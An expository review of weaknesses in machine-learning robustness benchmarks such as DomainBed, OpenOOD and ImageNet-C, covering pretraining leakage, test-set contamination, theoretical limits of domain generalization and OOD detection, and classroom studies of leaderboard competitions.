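Other researchers question the goal of minimizing average error. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives an example with two prediction rules. One has an error of 30% in every domain, while the other has no errors in half of the domains and an error of 50% in the rest. ERM picks the second rule because its average error is only 25%, but a hospital where that rule has an error of 50% would much prefer the first. Another method, EQRM, lets the user choose the approximate probability that the model's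 error in a new domain will stay below a given level. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that EQRM beats ERM on DomainBed's average, but warns that comparing algorithms by average performance alone can mislead.

*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) proves that pooled training (ERM) is not the best choice in a setting where the relation between input and label differs between domains, as it does for rents in different cities. DomainBed has little data of this kind, so its results are weak evidence of how ERM would compare with other methods on it.

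### Leakage through pretraining on ImageNet

DomainBed's ResNet-50 is pretrained on ImageNet, so it has already learned from photographs like those in some of the test domains. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023; presented at CVPR 2024) tested how much of the score comes from this pretraining.

One experiment compared two ways of using the training domains. Linear probing keeps the pretrained network as it is and trains only a new last layer, while fine-tuning adjusts the whole network. Fine-tuning should score higher if the network learns most of what it needs from the training domains. On Office-Home, however, linear probing scored higher, with 67.9% against 65.5%. On the photographs in PACS the two scored about the same, at 97.7% and 97.4%, but on its sketches fine-tuning scored 77.1% and linear probing 45.9%.

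Linear probing mostly compared better with fine-tuning on test domains that were more similar to ImageNet. Yu and colleagues measured each domain's distance from ImageNet with a standard statistic for comparing sets of images. On Office-Home's photographs, the closest domain at a distance of 57, linear probing did about 5% better than fine-tuning in relative terms. On PACS sketches, the farthest at 210, it did 40% worse.

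They then replaced the pretrained weights with ones from MoCo-v2, a self-supervised method that learns from images without labels. Fine-tuning now scored higher on Office-Home, at 57.3% against 43.4%. Replacing the ResNet-50 with a smaller network or a vision transformer, both still pretrained with labels, did not have this effect.

These results show convincingly that pretraining accounts for much of the accuracy on photographs. It is less clear whether this should be called leakage. Fine-tuning can damage good general features, in which case linear probing would outperform it even if the pretraining data contained nothing specific to the test domain. MoCo-v2 removes the labels from pretraining but keeps the photographs, so the model has still been trained on photographs before the test. Strong pretrained weights are useful to someone building a product, but they become a problem when a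 researcher credits the resulting accuracy to a method for learning from several domains.

### Leakage through selection on test data

Training-domain validation does not fully prevent selection on the test domain. Yu and colleagues point out that a researcher can look at test results first, use them to narrow the range of hyperparameters, and then follow DomainBed's rule within that range.

One experiment estimated how much selecting hyperparameters on test data can raise accuracy. It split the six domains of DomainNet into two groups of three, trained on one group and tested on the other, then reversed the roles, and did the same with NICO++. Choosing hyperparameters separately for each test domain raised accuracy by 0.07 to 1.26 points over training-domain validation. When a single choice had to serve three test domains, this advantage shrank by 35% to 79%, because settings that suit one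 domain often don't suit another.

A gain of about a point matters because no algorithm tested in DomainBed beat ERM by more than a point.

Yu and colleagues therefore recommend two changes to the protocol:

1. Start from self-supervised weights or train from scratch.
2. Test each trained model on several unseen domains.

They applied the second change only to DomainNet and NICO++, because datasets such as PACS have too few domains. To save computing time, they also reduced the number of networks per algorithm and test setting from 60 to 12.

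The new protocol changed the ranking of the ten algorithms tested. With MoCo-v2 weights, Fishr, the method in one of the Technion seminar's papers, fell from third to eighth, below ERM. Self-challenging, whose evaluation on PACS the Tübingen textbook criticizes, rose from seventh to second. SWAD came first under every protocol and beat ERM by two to three points, so its advantage does not seem to depend on ImageNet labels.

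Some changes of rank mean little, since second and seventh place on the leaderboard for vision transformers are only 0.4 points apart. Better evidence for the new protocol comes from comparing its rankings with those of networks trained from scratch, which rule out leakage from pretraining. The rank correlation with the from-scratch leaderboard is 0.26 under the old protocol and about 0.6 with self-supervised weights.

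### When a model has already trained on the unseen style

Drawings are a new style for a network trained only on ImageNet, but not for CLIP, which learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web.

Teterwak and colleagues looked for DomainBed images in LAION-400M, a public web collection that researchers use to train open versions of CLIP. In samples of 200 images per dataset, they found near-exact copies of 9% of the images from PACS, 8% from Office-Home and 7.5% from DomainNet. They found no copies of images from the wildlife dataset Terra Incognita or of the satellite images in WILDS. OpenAI's CLIP, without training on the datasets themselves, classified 96.1% of PACS images correctly but only 23.1% of Terra Incognita's and 19.7% of the satellite images. Copies cannot explain all of that difference, since CLIP scored 82.4% on VLCS, where the team also found no copies.

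In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed training images that closely resembled the test images and trained CLIP again. They did this for ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and four other test sets. They started with 200 million LAION images and added ImageNet's training photographs. For each test image, they found the most similar ImageNet photograph and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that photograph was. The remaining collection was no closer to the test images than ImageNet is.

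Deleting 8.3 million training images that were highly similar to those in ImageNet-Sketch lowered CLIP's accuracy on that test from 50.2% to 44.8%. Deleting 5.7 million for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. The team estimated that a network trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would classify only about 14% of the sketches correctly. They concluded that highly similar images contribute to CLIP's success but are not the main reason for it.

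However, the deletion left many drawings in the data. If the test image was a sketch of a dog, the procedure removed similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of many other things. A network could still learn from these what sketches look like.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, filtered training images by style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, renditions or ambiguous, and used most of these labels to train classifiers to sort the rest. Using strict thresholds, they obtained 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also used the classifiers to find that at least 6.4% of the images left over from the 2023 experiment were renditions.

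The team then trained CLIP models from scratch on collections of equal size and tested them on cleaned versions of several standard test sets. The table gives average accuracy.

| Training data, 57 million images | Natural test images | Rendition test images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

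Removing renditions from the training data cuts accuracy on renditions by more than half but hardly changes accuracy on natural images. Putting them back restores the lost accuracy, so the loss is not a side effect of the filtering. The ratio between the first two rows was stable for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, though the full LAION-400M is much larger.

The two studies' results are consistent if we distinguish copies from styles. Removing close matches from the training data lowers CLIP's score by a few points, while removing the whole style eliminates most of its advantage on drawings. The later paper, by largely the same team, explicitly challenges the earlier one's conclusion. A high CLIP score on ImageNet-R is therefore good evidence that CLIP can classify cartoons, but weak evidence that it could handle a style missing from its training data.

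In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) measured how well an open version of CLIP matched each DomainBed image with its correct label before any further training, then split the test images into well-matched and poorly matched groups. CLIPood, the best single method, scored 84.7% on the well-matched images and 57.1% on the poorly matched ones. ERM scored 71.1% and 47.0%, so specialized methods still helped on the poorly matched images.

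Some of the poorly matched images are hard even for a model trained on data from the test domain, which scored only 75.8% on that set, against 91.0% on the well-matched set. But CLIPood trailed that model by about 19 points on the poorly matched set and only 6 points on the well-matched set, which suggests that current methods rely heavily on what models learned in pretraining.

### Familiar objects in OOD test sets

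Tests of OOD detection can go wrong in the opposite way, when supposedly unfamiliar images contain familiar things. For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 random images from each of the main OOD test sets for ImageNet classifiers. They counted an image as familiar if it showed an object from any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, even in the background.

By this standard, 59.5% of the images in Places were familiar, as were 57.0% in Species, 41.6% in SSB-hard, 25.6% in Textures and 20.2% in ImageNet-O. The share was 4.9% in OpenImage-O and 2.5% in the iNaturalist plants. Sometimes the classes overlap, as with "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases the overlap is accidental, as with the "striped" images in Textures, which often show zebras.

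Test images that contain familiar objects penalize good models. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a picture of a flying fox, a kind of bat, with oranges behind it. A vision transformer recognized the oranges, which are an ImageNet class, and was confident enough to accept the image, so the benchmark counted an error. A weaker ResNet-50 guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and got credit for flagging the image. On Species, more than 85% of one strong detector's apparent misses were images with familiar objects.

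The effect on a score can be large. Suppose a perfect detector treats the 41.6% of familiar images in SSB-hard exactly like other familiar images. It ranks a familiar image correctly against the other 58.4% every time, and against the contaminated ones half of the time. Its AUROC would be 58.4% + 41.6%/2, or about 79%. SSB-hard is one of the two near-OOD sets for ImageNet in OpenOOD version 1.5, so a student who assumes that 100% is attainable there may judge detectors too harshly. (OpenOOD's copy has slightly fewer classes than the original, so its exact share may differ.)

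A user who cares only about the main object might want a detector to flag a flying fox as unfamiliar even if a familiar class appears in the background. Bitterwolf and colleagues instead follow the usual test assumption that no familiar class appears anywhere in the image. They built NINCO to meet this stricter definition and personally checked every image in its 64 classes. On NINCO, many detectors did not consistently improve on the maximum softmax probability.

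### Whether the suites deserve credit for exposing these faults

Defenders of benchmark suites can reply that researchers found all these faults because the tests were public. Bitterwolf and colleagues could open the image files, and Yu and colleagues could change two parts of DomainBed's procedure and rerun the algorithms. Outside researchers could not do either with a company's private test set.

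*A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) credits DomainBed with showing that controlled model selection can erase many claimed gains. Its experiment compares a new method with a fresh run of DomainBed's ERM and keeps test-domain data out of model selection. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) compares ways to choose among 51 saved versions of each network in 540 DomainBed runs. It also discloses that its authors had not fixed every part of their analysis before seeing results.

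The reply is persuasive about selection rules, which DomainBed made visible from the start. It is weaker for faults that every user of a suite inherits. ImageNet pretraining was already customary when PACS appeared, and DomainBed made it part of the standard procedure. OpenOOD version 1.5 adopted the carefully checked NINCO, but it also adopted SSB-hard. People can find such problems in public files, but only if they check them.

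### What students would notice in an assignment

Course documents offer little direct evidence of whether assignments make students aware of these problems, but the software gives some indication. In DomainBed, a single command runs the experiments, applies all three selection rules and produces a table for each. A student who runs it will at least see that the same algorithm has three scores, though not necessarily why. The pretrained weights are much easier to miss because the standard code loads them before training begins. With OpenOOD, a student can compute an AUROC without looking at any of the images.

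An assignment could expose each problem with little effort. Students can apply training-domain and test-domain validation to the same trained networks, so that comparison needs no extra training. Linear probing updates only one layer, so it is feasible even with limited computing power, and a project like Stanford's, which rewards students for explaining a result, would give them a reason to try it. For OOD detection, they could look at 50 random pictures from Textures. If the share that Bitterwolf and colleagues found is right, about 13 of them will contain something that an ImageNet classifier ought to recognize.

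## What theory says a finite list of shifts can represent

Even after researchers fix faulty test images and selection rules, a suite has a finite number of test conditions. Results on those conditions support claims about other conditions only under an assumption that connects the two. Theorists have worked out which assumptions are sufficient, but most are hard to check with the training data alone.

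### Why no method works under every shift

Suppose a tumour detector learns from labelled slides at one hospital and unlimited unlabelled slides from a second. In two possible worlds, the first hospital's slides have the same labels, but every slide at the second hospital that shows a tumour in one world shows healthy tissue in the other. The training data are identical in both worlds, so the detector gives the same answers. Each answer about a slide from the second hospital is right in one world and wrong in the other, so the detector's two error rates there add up to 100%, and in at least one world it does no better than a coin toss.

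Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, made this argument precise. They examined three assumptions that researchers use to connect training data Q with new data P:

- Covariate shift: the right answer for any given input stays the same.
- Similar inputs: Q and P give nearly the same probability to every region on which two of the available classifiers could disagree. The largest difference in probability is d.
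- A shared classifier: at least one available classifier does well on both. The lowest possible sum of its two error rates is λ.

Similar inputs and a shared classifier are sufficient together. Every available classifier h then satisfies

Err_P(h) ≤ Err_Q(h) + λ + d

so a classifier with a 5% error on the old data has at most 10% on the new data if λ is 2% and d is 3%. If either of these assumptions is missing, covariate shift cannot replace it. For any learning method and any amount of data, there is then a case in which the error on the new data is at least 50%, with a probability of at least one half.

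One of the paper's examples uses numbers between 0 and 1 as inputs. The training inputs are the odd multiples of a tiny number, all labeled 0, and the new inputs are the even multiples, all labeled 1. The two sets are so finely interleaved that any interval contains nearly the same share of each. Covariate shift also holds, because no input occurs in both sets and therefore none has two labels. Yet a simple threshold classifier that is perfect on the odd multiples gets almost all the even ones wrong.

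A photograph from a new hospital almost never occurs in the training set, so almost any labelling of the new photographs is compatible with covariate shift. The training data may therefore not be enough to determine which model would be right both before and after the change. Domain generalization is harder still because the learner doesn't even have unlabelled data from the new domain.

Standard remedies have the same limit. Reweighting gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new data. Ben-David and colleagues describe two tasks with the same labelled training data and the same unlabelled new data. Reweighting reduces the error on the new data from nearly 100% to nearly zero in the first task, and raises it from nearly zero to nearly 100% in the second. A student who tried reweighting on a benchmark like the first task could not tell from the training data that a later application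 was like the second.

Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, slides on Columbia University's website, gives a related bound that separates the sources of error. With high probability, the error on new data is at most

best possible error + learning cost + 2 × change in labelling + 2 × d_TV

The change in labelling is the average difference between the old and new labelling rules. The total variation distance, d_TV, measures how much the inputs have changed on a scale from 0 to 1. More training data from the old distribution reduces only the model's error on that distribution. If the old inputs are photographs and the new ones are sketches, d_TV is close to 1 and the bound exceeds 100%, so it gives no information about whether the model will fail.

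Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that even under very strong assumptions, the amount of data needed to adapt to a new setting can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Most of these data can be unlabelled examples from the new setting, which are often much cheaper than labelled ones.

### When a detector can learn what is unfamiliar

OOD detection has a similar difficulty, because a detector must recognize inputs without having seen examples of them. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when this is possible. Each situation D in their theory pairs a familiar distribution with an unfamiliar one, and the algorithm sees only familiar data. Detection is learnable over a collection of situations if, given enough data, one algorithm comes as close as we like to the best available detector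 in all of them:

E_S[R_D(A(S)) − min_h R_D(h)] ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) → 0 as n grows

S is a sample of n familiar inputs, and A(S) is the detector that the algorithm produces from S. R_D measures a detector's errors on the mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The minimum is over all detectors h that the algorithm could have produced, and the same ε(n) must work for every D in the collection.

If the collection includes every possible situation, detection is not learnable, because the familiar and unfamiliar distributions may overlap. Suppose the same kind of blurry grey picture makes up 20% of familiar inputs and 20% of unfamiliar ones. The best detector accepts such pictures if unfamiliar inputs are rare and flags them if they are common, but the training data contain no information about how common unfamiliar inputs will be.

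Ruling out overlap doesn't solve the problem. For common types of network and score, including the maximum softmax probability, Fang and colleagues proved that detection over all non-overlapping situations is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images satisfy this condition, but that offers limited reassurance. With finitely many possible images, a detector could work by accepting exactly those it has already seen and flagging the rest, but only after it had seen nearly all the familiar ones. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, so there are 256³⁰⁷² possible images.

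Detection is more feasible for far-OOD data, where a gap separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Under some further conditions, a detector based on nearest neighbours approaches the best possible result on such data. Near-OOD detection may not be learnable, because the distributions may overlap, and Fang and colleagues leave the question open. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the impossibility results to the AUROC, OpenOOD's main metric.

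*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) reached more favourable results by relaxing the definition. In its "non-uniform" version, the amount of data needed can differ between situations, whereas the stricter "uniform" version requires one fixed amount to suffice for all of them. The table compares the two.

| Assumption about the data | Learnable, non-uniform | Learnable, uniform |
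| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap | No | No |
| A gap of more than τ separates them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a limited size |
| No overlap, and one of the two distributions has a suitably smooth density | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a limited size |
| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex (it has no holes or dents) | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
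| The same, and the familiar distribution has a density | Yes | No |

The positive result for the gap uses a detector that accepts an input only if, under the assumption, no unfamiliar distribution could have produced it. The detector therefore accepts whatever lies within τ of a training example. With training examples at 2 and 5 and τ = 1, it accepts everything from 1 to 3 and from 4 to 6. If the assumption holds, it never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as more examples fill the familiar region. But if the true gap is smaller than τ, the guarantee fails. For example, the detector would accept an unfamiliar input at 2.5.

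Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and OOD benchmarks have favourable properties. They cite ImageNet and ImageNet-O as a benchmark pair with the kind of separation many detectors rely on. If they are right, a high OpenOOD score is evidence about unfamiliar inputs that are separated in the same way. A user would still need reason to expect that separation in deployment.

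### Test domains as draws from a population

A suite can support a general claim if its test domains are independent random draws from one population of domains. Suppose a model fails at a share p of the hospitals in some population, where failing might mean an accuracy below 90%. The probability that it passes at k randomly drawn hospitals is (1 − p)ᵏ. If p were 45%, the model would pass at five out of five only about 5% of the time. After five passes, a researcher can therefore reject failure rates above 45% with 95% confidence. In general, the upper bound after k passes and no failures is

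1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Domains tested, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The bound depends on the number of hospitals, not the number of slides. Another 10,000 slides from the same five hospitals would show more precisely whether the model passes at each, but the bound would still be 45%. The shifted test set in Camelyon17 comes from one hospital, so by the same reasoning a model that passes there could still fail on up to 95% of the population. A single failure also raises the bound considerably. A model that passes on 14 of 15 domains could still fail on up to 28% of the population.

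The calculation also requires that nobody used the test domains to choose the model. On PACS, researchers test on four styles but train a different network for each, so the four results don't describe the failure rate of any one network.

The bound applies only to the population sampled. If researchers draw hospitals from a register of US hospitals in 2026, it does not apply to hospitals in Kenya, or to the same US hospitals after they buy new scanners. The bound also counts hospitals rather than patients, so the failures could be concentrated in the largest hospitals.

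The 18% does not apply to ImageNet-C, even though it has exactly 15 corruptions, because Hendrycks and Dietterich picked them by hand. Several are closely related, such as the three kinds of noise, and there is no register of corruptions to draw from at random. Passing all 15 shows only that a model handles those 15. Any wider claim needs a different argument, such as evidence that artificial blur resembles real blur. The hospitals and cameras in WILDS could in principle be random draws, but the shifts themselves were not chosen at random.

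The assumption of a common population is still worth teaching. A student who has to name the population before calculating the bound will soon notice that nobody can sample from "all the ways the world might change".

### Protection against every distribution within a distance

Distributionally robust optimization, the method that Beery treated at greatest length at MIT, covers every distribution Q within a distance ε of the training data instead of a finite list of shifts. But the user still has to decide beforehand which shifts are worth protecting against in order to choose ε. Suppose the distance is total variation and a classifier is wrong on 10% of the training distribution. Its error is then at most 15% under any Q within a distance of 0.05, but at a distance of 0.9 the limit is 100%. An ε high enough to include every conceivable shift therefore gives no useful guarantee.

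The choice of distance matters as much as the size of the limit. Another common measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from the training distribution, is infinite whenever Q includes inputs that the training distribution never produces. If the training distribution consists of photographs, a finite limit on this divergence can allow large changes in the mix of photographs, but it can't allow any sketches. Distances based on changes in pixel values allow new images, but under these distances a small change of viewpoint, which alters most pixels, can be larger than noise that makes a classifier give the wrong answer.

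Some versions of the method do use a list. Dimitriadis and colleagues describe it as minimizing the worst error over predefined groups or sets of perturbations. If the groups are two hospitals with errors of 10% and 20%, no mixture of the two can have an error above 20%. Risk extrapolation, one of the methods on Gokhale's reading list, goes outside this range. It might weight the worse hospital at 150% and the better one at −50%, which gives 25%. Training on this figure penalizes differences in error between the hospitals, in the hope that the model will cope with a more extreme version of the way they differ. This may not help with a third hospital that differs from both in some other way.

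### ControlledShifts, a suite that can keep growing

If every list is too short, one response is to make it easy to add to. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, did this for models that predict where vehicles and other road users will move next. They create a test from existing recordings in two steps:

1. A characterization function c describes every traffic scene by some property, such as the number of road users who have no influence on the car's decisions.
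2. A splitting function f uses this description to decide which scenes to hold back for testing, for example the 15% with the highest number.

The suite has three such tests, built from about 45,000 scenes in a dataset from Waymo, a self-driving car company. One holds back from training the scenes with many irrelevant road users and removes those users from the test scenes, a change that ideally would not affect a model's predictions. Another holds back the scenes with the highest safety-relevance scores, such as those where several vehicles cross the car's path. The last converts each road map into a network of points and lines, groups similar maps and holds back the most distinctive groups.

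The team tested five models on each. One of their five error measures, the distance between the true end of a path and the nearest of six predictions, rose by an average of 21% with irrelevant road users, 11% in the safety-relevant scenes and 13% on the unfamiliar maps, compared with less than 1% when the team split the data at random. The rate of predicted collisions rose by 26% in the safety-relevant scenes but fell in the other two tests. Someone who tested only one axis could have reported that shift makes collisions either more or less common, depending on the axis. The team trained each model only once per test, so smaller differences between models may be due to chance.

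Adding another test requires only a new pair of functions c and f, so the suite could grow from three tests to 300. It would still be a list, because someone has to choose a property and a rule for dividing the scenes for each test. All the scenes come from the same recordings. If none of Waymo's cars ever followed a truck loaded with stop signs, no choice of c and f could put that truck in the test set. Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that a vehicle may encounter shifts outside their three axes, and suggest adding other axes, such as a move to a new region.

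Automating the choice does not remove this limit. Dimitriadis and colleagues used an evolutionary search to find progressively harder ways to split 40 tabular datasets. The program chose the individual splits, but it searched only among connected regions of the existing data. Such a search may well find an unexpected weakness, but only of the kind it was written to look for.

### Defining novelty without a list

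Boult and colleagues argue that any enumerable set of transformations is a closed world. They offer an alternative definition, with functions for judging whether a given situation is novel, that does not require a way to generate novel situations. They compare it to defining a circle by an equation, which lets us check whether any given point lies on the circle without having a procedure for drawing it.

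The main function, D, measures how much two states of the world differ for the purposes of a task. In simplified form, a state w is novel if

D(w, w′) > δ for every earlier state w′

where δ is the largest difference that the task can ignore. The comparison uses everything the system has encountered, whether or not it remembers it. The framework applies the same idea separately to the world, to what the system can observe, and to its internal state, since a change in the world may not be visible to its sensors.

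Novelty is not always harmful, so a second function measures regret, the extra loss from the action a that the system took instead of the best action a*:

Regret(w, a) = loss(w, a) − loss(w, a*)

Boult and colleagues illustrate the difference with CartPole, a simulation in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The program observes the position and speed of the cart and the angle and speed of the pole, but not gravity. When the researchers changed gravity or the length of the pole, the program's predictions became less accurate, but it balanced the pole just as well. It failed when they made the push much weaker or stronger. All of these worlds can be novel by the dissimilarity measure, but only some cause regret.

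The contrasting approach is a constructive theory, for which Boult and colleagues cite Pat Langley's 2020 work on open-world learning. A constructive theory describes environments and the transformations between them, so researchers can use it to produce test cases. Boult and colleagues consider any such theory incomplete but accept that one can be consistent with their framework.

Their objection is correct about coverage, but experimenters still need the constructive approach because they have to produce novel situations to test an agent. The implicit definition is also less open than it first appears, since someone has to choose D and δ, and a poor choice can hide the changes that matter. The framework does not predict which novelties will do harm either. Boult and colleagues point out that nobody can know the risk of an unknown item until it becomes known.

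### Hiding the novelty from developers

Evaluators can also keep the test conditions secret. SAIL-ON, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, separated the teams that created novelties from the teams that built agents. For example, an agent might play a board game as usual until the dice or the rules changed without warning. Evaluators could then measure whether it noticed and how well it kept playing. The developers knew that something would change, but they could not tune the agent to the specific change.

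A public suite cannot offer this protection, because anyone can download ImageNet-C and try techniques until the score rises, even without training on the 15 corruptions. When the novelties are hidden, success has to come from more general preparation.

However, someone also has to write the hidden novelties. *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty* (2021) describes tests with new characters, new writers and new backgrounds, and stresses that experimenters must properly define novelty in the world before they can assess how an agent handles it. A hidden test is therefore still a list to the experimenters. If they wrote 1,000 novelties and drew 15 at random, and an agent coped with all 15, they could conclude with 95% confidence that it would fail on at most about 18% of the 1,000. This result would not cover a novelty that the experimenters never thought of. Hiding the novelties also works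 only until developers learn what they were and can prepare for them.

### What a finite test can refute

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues made a broader criticism in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). The title refers to a children's book in which Grover, from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. He eventually reaches a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside. Raji and colleagues argue that researchers make a similar mistake when they treat benchmarks such as ImageNet as measures of general abilities like visual understanding. Any dataset is finite and comes from a particular context, so enlarging a benchmark does not make it general. They recommend using benchmarks for specific, well-described tasks, alongside other kinds of evaluation.

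This criticism applies to claims about robustness as a general ability. A suite's name or summary score can encourage such claims, but its test conditions cannot support them. The criticism is weaker against a narrow claim, such as that a classifier tolerates a given amount of JPEG compression.

A finite test can refute a claim of robustness even though it can't establish one. If a developer claims that a classifier works in all weather, reliable evidence that it fails in fog disproves the claim, even if fog wasn't chosen at random from a population of weather conditions. Hand-picking conditions invalidates the calculation of an upper bound, but it helps here because an evaluator can look for the conditions most likely to cause failure.

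Claims about failure rates show the same asymmetry. Suppose a developer claims that a tumour detector fails at no more than 10% of hospitals. If it fails at three of five randomly drawn hospitals, the claim is hard to defend, because a result at least that bad would occur less than 1% of the time if the claim were true. If it passes at all five, the failure rate could still be as high as 45%.

A bad result refutes a robustness claim only if the test is sound and the claim is specific enough to fail. Inspection of OOD test sets showed that some "unfamiliar" pictures contain familiar objects, such as oranges in the background, so a detector that accepts one may be right. A promise of "improved robustness" is too vague to refute, because the developer can respond to bad results in fog by saying that the promise was about blur.

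This reply is a good defence of using suites in courses, provided students treat a score as a test of a stated claim. Before running ImageNet-C, they could write down what result would prove them wrong. They could also copy SAIL-ON's arrangement, with half the class preparing shifts in secret while the other half trains the models. The hidden shifts would be limited to what their classmates thought of, but the students training the models would at least have to prepare for changes they could not look up.

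## What classroom studies show about leaderboards and learning

Education researchers have studied class competitions mainly through exam results and course feedback, neither of which measures how well a student can predict a model's failures on new data.

### Exam results after a competition

Polak and Cook (2021), in *A Study on Student Performance, Engagement, and Experience*, ran what seems to be the most careful experiment so far. They used Kaggle InClass, a service that lets instructors set up a prediction competition with a leaderboard for a single course. At the University of Melbourne, they randomly assigned 61 postgraduates to one of two competitions. One group predicted house prices at auction, a regression problem because the answer is a number. The other group classified emails as spam or legitimate. Polak and Cook then calculated a ratio for each student and topic:

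performance on a topic = % correct on the topic's questions / % correct on the whole exam

A student with 77% on the regression questions and 70% overall has a ratio of 1.1 for regression. Dividing by the overall result keeps students who are good at everything from distorting the comparison.

Each group's median ratio was above 1 for the topic of its own competition and lower for the other topic, and the differences in medians were statistically significant. The slides for the talk *Do data competitions improve learning?* give counts instead of a standardized effect size. On the regression questions, 12 students from the regression group and 7 from the classification group outperformed. On the classification questions, 11 students from the classification group and 3 from the regression group did. If the groups were about equal in size, chance could easily produce the first gap but would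 less often produce the second.

Both groups took part in a competition, so the experiment doesn't compare competing with not competing. The ratio is also relative, so a student who moves ten hours of study from classification to regression will probably raise one ratio and lower the other, perhaps with no change in the exam total. The result is therefore good evidence that a competition directs learning towards its topic, but weaker evidence that students learn more overall.

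Polak and Cook also compared 34 postgraduates at Monash University, who entered a regression competition, with 141 undergraduates who did not. The competitors again did relatively better on regression. But this comparison was not randomized, and the two groups also differed in other ways, including their entry requirements.

At both universities, students who submitted predictions more often tended to do better in the competition, but submission frequency was only weakly related to exam performance. Repeated attempts to climb a leaderboard may therefore teach little that an exam measures, although struggling students may have submitted more often to catch up.

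For distribution shift, the most important detail is how the competition data are divided. Polak and Cook advise instructors to split them randomly into training and test sets. Kaggle also keeps part of the test results private until the end, which protects against overfitting to the leaderboard. But under a random split, the hidden data still come from the same distribution as the training data. Students can win such a competition without encountering any shift, so a higher exam score afterwards is no evidence that they understand it. An instructor could introduce a shift by having students train their models on auctions in Melbourne and test them on auctions in Sydney.

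### Motivation

More evidence that students like competitions comes from *Acoustic Scene Classification* (2018), in which instructors describe a compulsory Kaggle competition in a graduate pattern recognition course. Students gave the course high ratings, and many called the competition motivating. One praised it for letting "those with time and motivation" push themselves, which suggests that students with less time may have gained less.

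Instructors at the US military academy at West Point used one competition as a class project and another as part of a final exam. They report a very positive response in *Kaggle Classroom Competitions* (2020), an article from the operations research society INFORMS. Most of the students Polak and Cook surveyed also enjoyed competing and felt that it improved their understanding.

These reports give good reason to expect that students will work on a leaderboard assignment. But they don't include a test of what students understood about generalization, which is a model's ability to do well on data it has not seen. A student can enjoy raising a score from 85% to 87% without asking where the test data came from.

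### Errors in student projects

Researchers can better assess students' understanding by examining how they use test data. In *Identifying Common Errors in Open-Ended Machine Learning Projects*, Skripchuk, Shi and Price (2022) reviewed more than 2,500 code cells from 19 team projects by 63 students in an advanced undergraduate course. Misuse of test data was among the most common errors, along with mistakes in using software libraries and tuning hyperparameters.

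In *Common Errors in Machine Learning Projects*, Zimmermann, Allin and Zhang (2023) followed up with 30 project reports from another course, where the task was to get the highest accuracy on an unseen test set. They read reports instead of code because students justify their choices in reports. According to *Effective Strategies For Teaching Machine Learning* (Moosvi, Fund and colleagues, 2026), 93% of the projects in this research mishandled evaluation data in some way. One error was failing to consider how the features in the test set differed from those in the training set, which is close to overlooking a distribution shift.

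Some of these errors can hide a shift completely. Suppose patients are 50 years old on average at the training hospital and 60 at the test hospital. Before training, a student subtracts the average age to centre the values on zero. If the student subtracts each hospital's own average, the model receives the same value for a 60-year-old at the test hospital as for a 50-year-old at the training hospital, and the shift in average age disappears from the data. The correct procedure is to subtract the training hospital's average from both. Moosvi and colleagues, six instructors at five North American universities, describe practice questions in which students see several versions of such code and choose the correct one.

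Many of the six also use data with several samples from the same person. A random split puts some of each person's samples in the training set and others in the test set, so the score overstates how well the model will do on someone new. To fix this, students have to hold out all the samples from some people, much as WILDS holds out whole hospitals. They can learn this from any suitable dataset.

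Neither Zimmermann and colleagues nor Skripchuk and colleagues compared students who had a ranking with students who did not, so their studies do not show that leaderboards cause the errors. Zimmermann and colleagues studied a project in which students tried to maximize test accuracy, but Skripchuk and colleagues found similar errors in open-ended projects. An error in code also does not always reflect a misconception. A student who scales the test data wrongly may understand the principle but have copied the wrong line. Singh, Fariha and Brooks (2024) sorted mistakes in introductory data science assignments into four groups, including misuse of libraries and misreadings of the problem.

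### How students think about shift

There appears to be no direct study of what students think distribution shift is, though research on teaching machine learning is scattered and one could easily exist. The closest work is about overfitting. In *Machine Learning Students Overfit to Overfitting*, Valdenegro-Toro and Sabatelli (2022) collected misconceptions from homework and exams in their own courses. They asked students what to do when validation loss is much higher than training loss. Some students diagnosed overfitting from training loss alone, and others believed that a network pretrained on ImageNet could not overfit.

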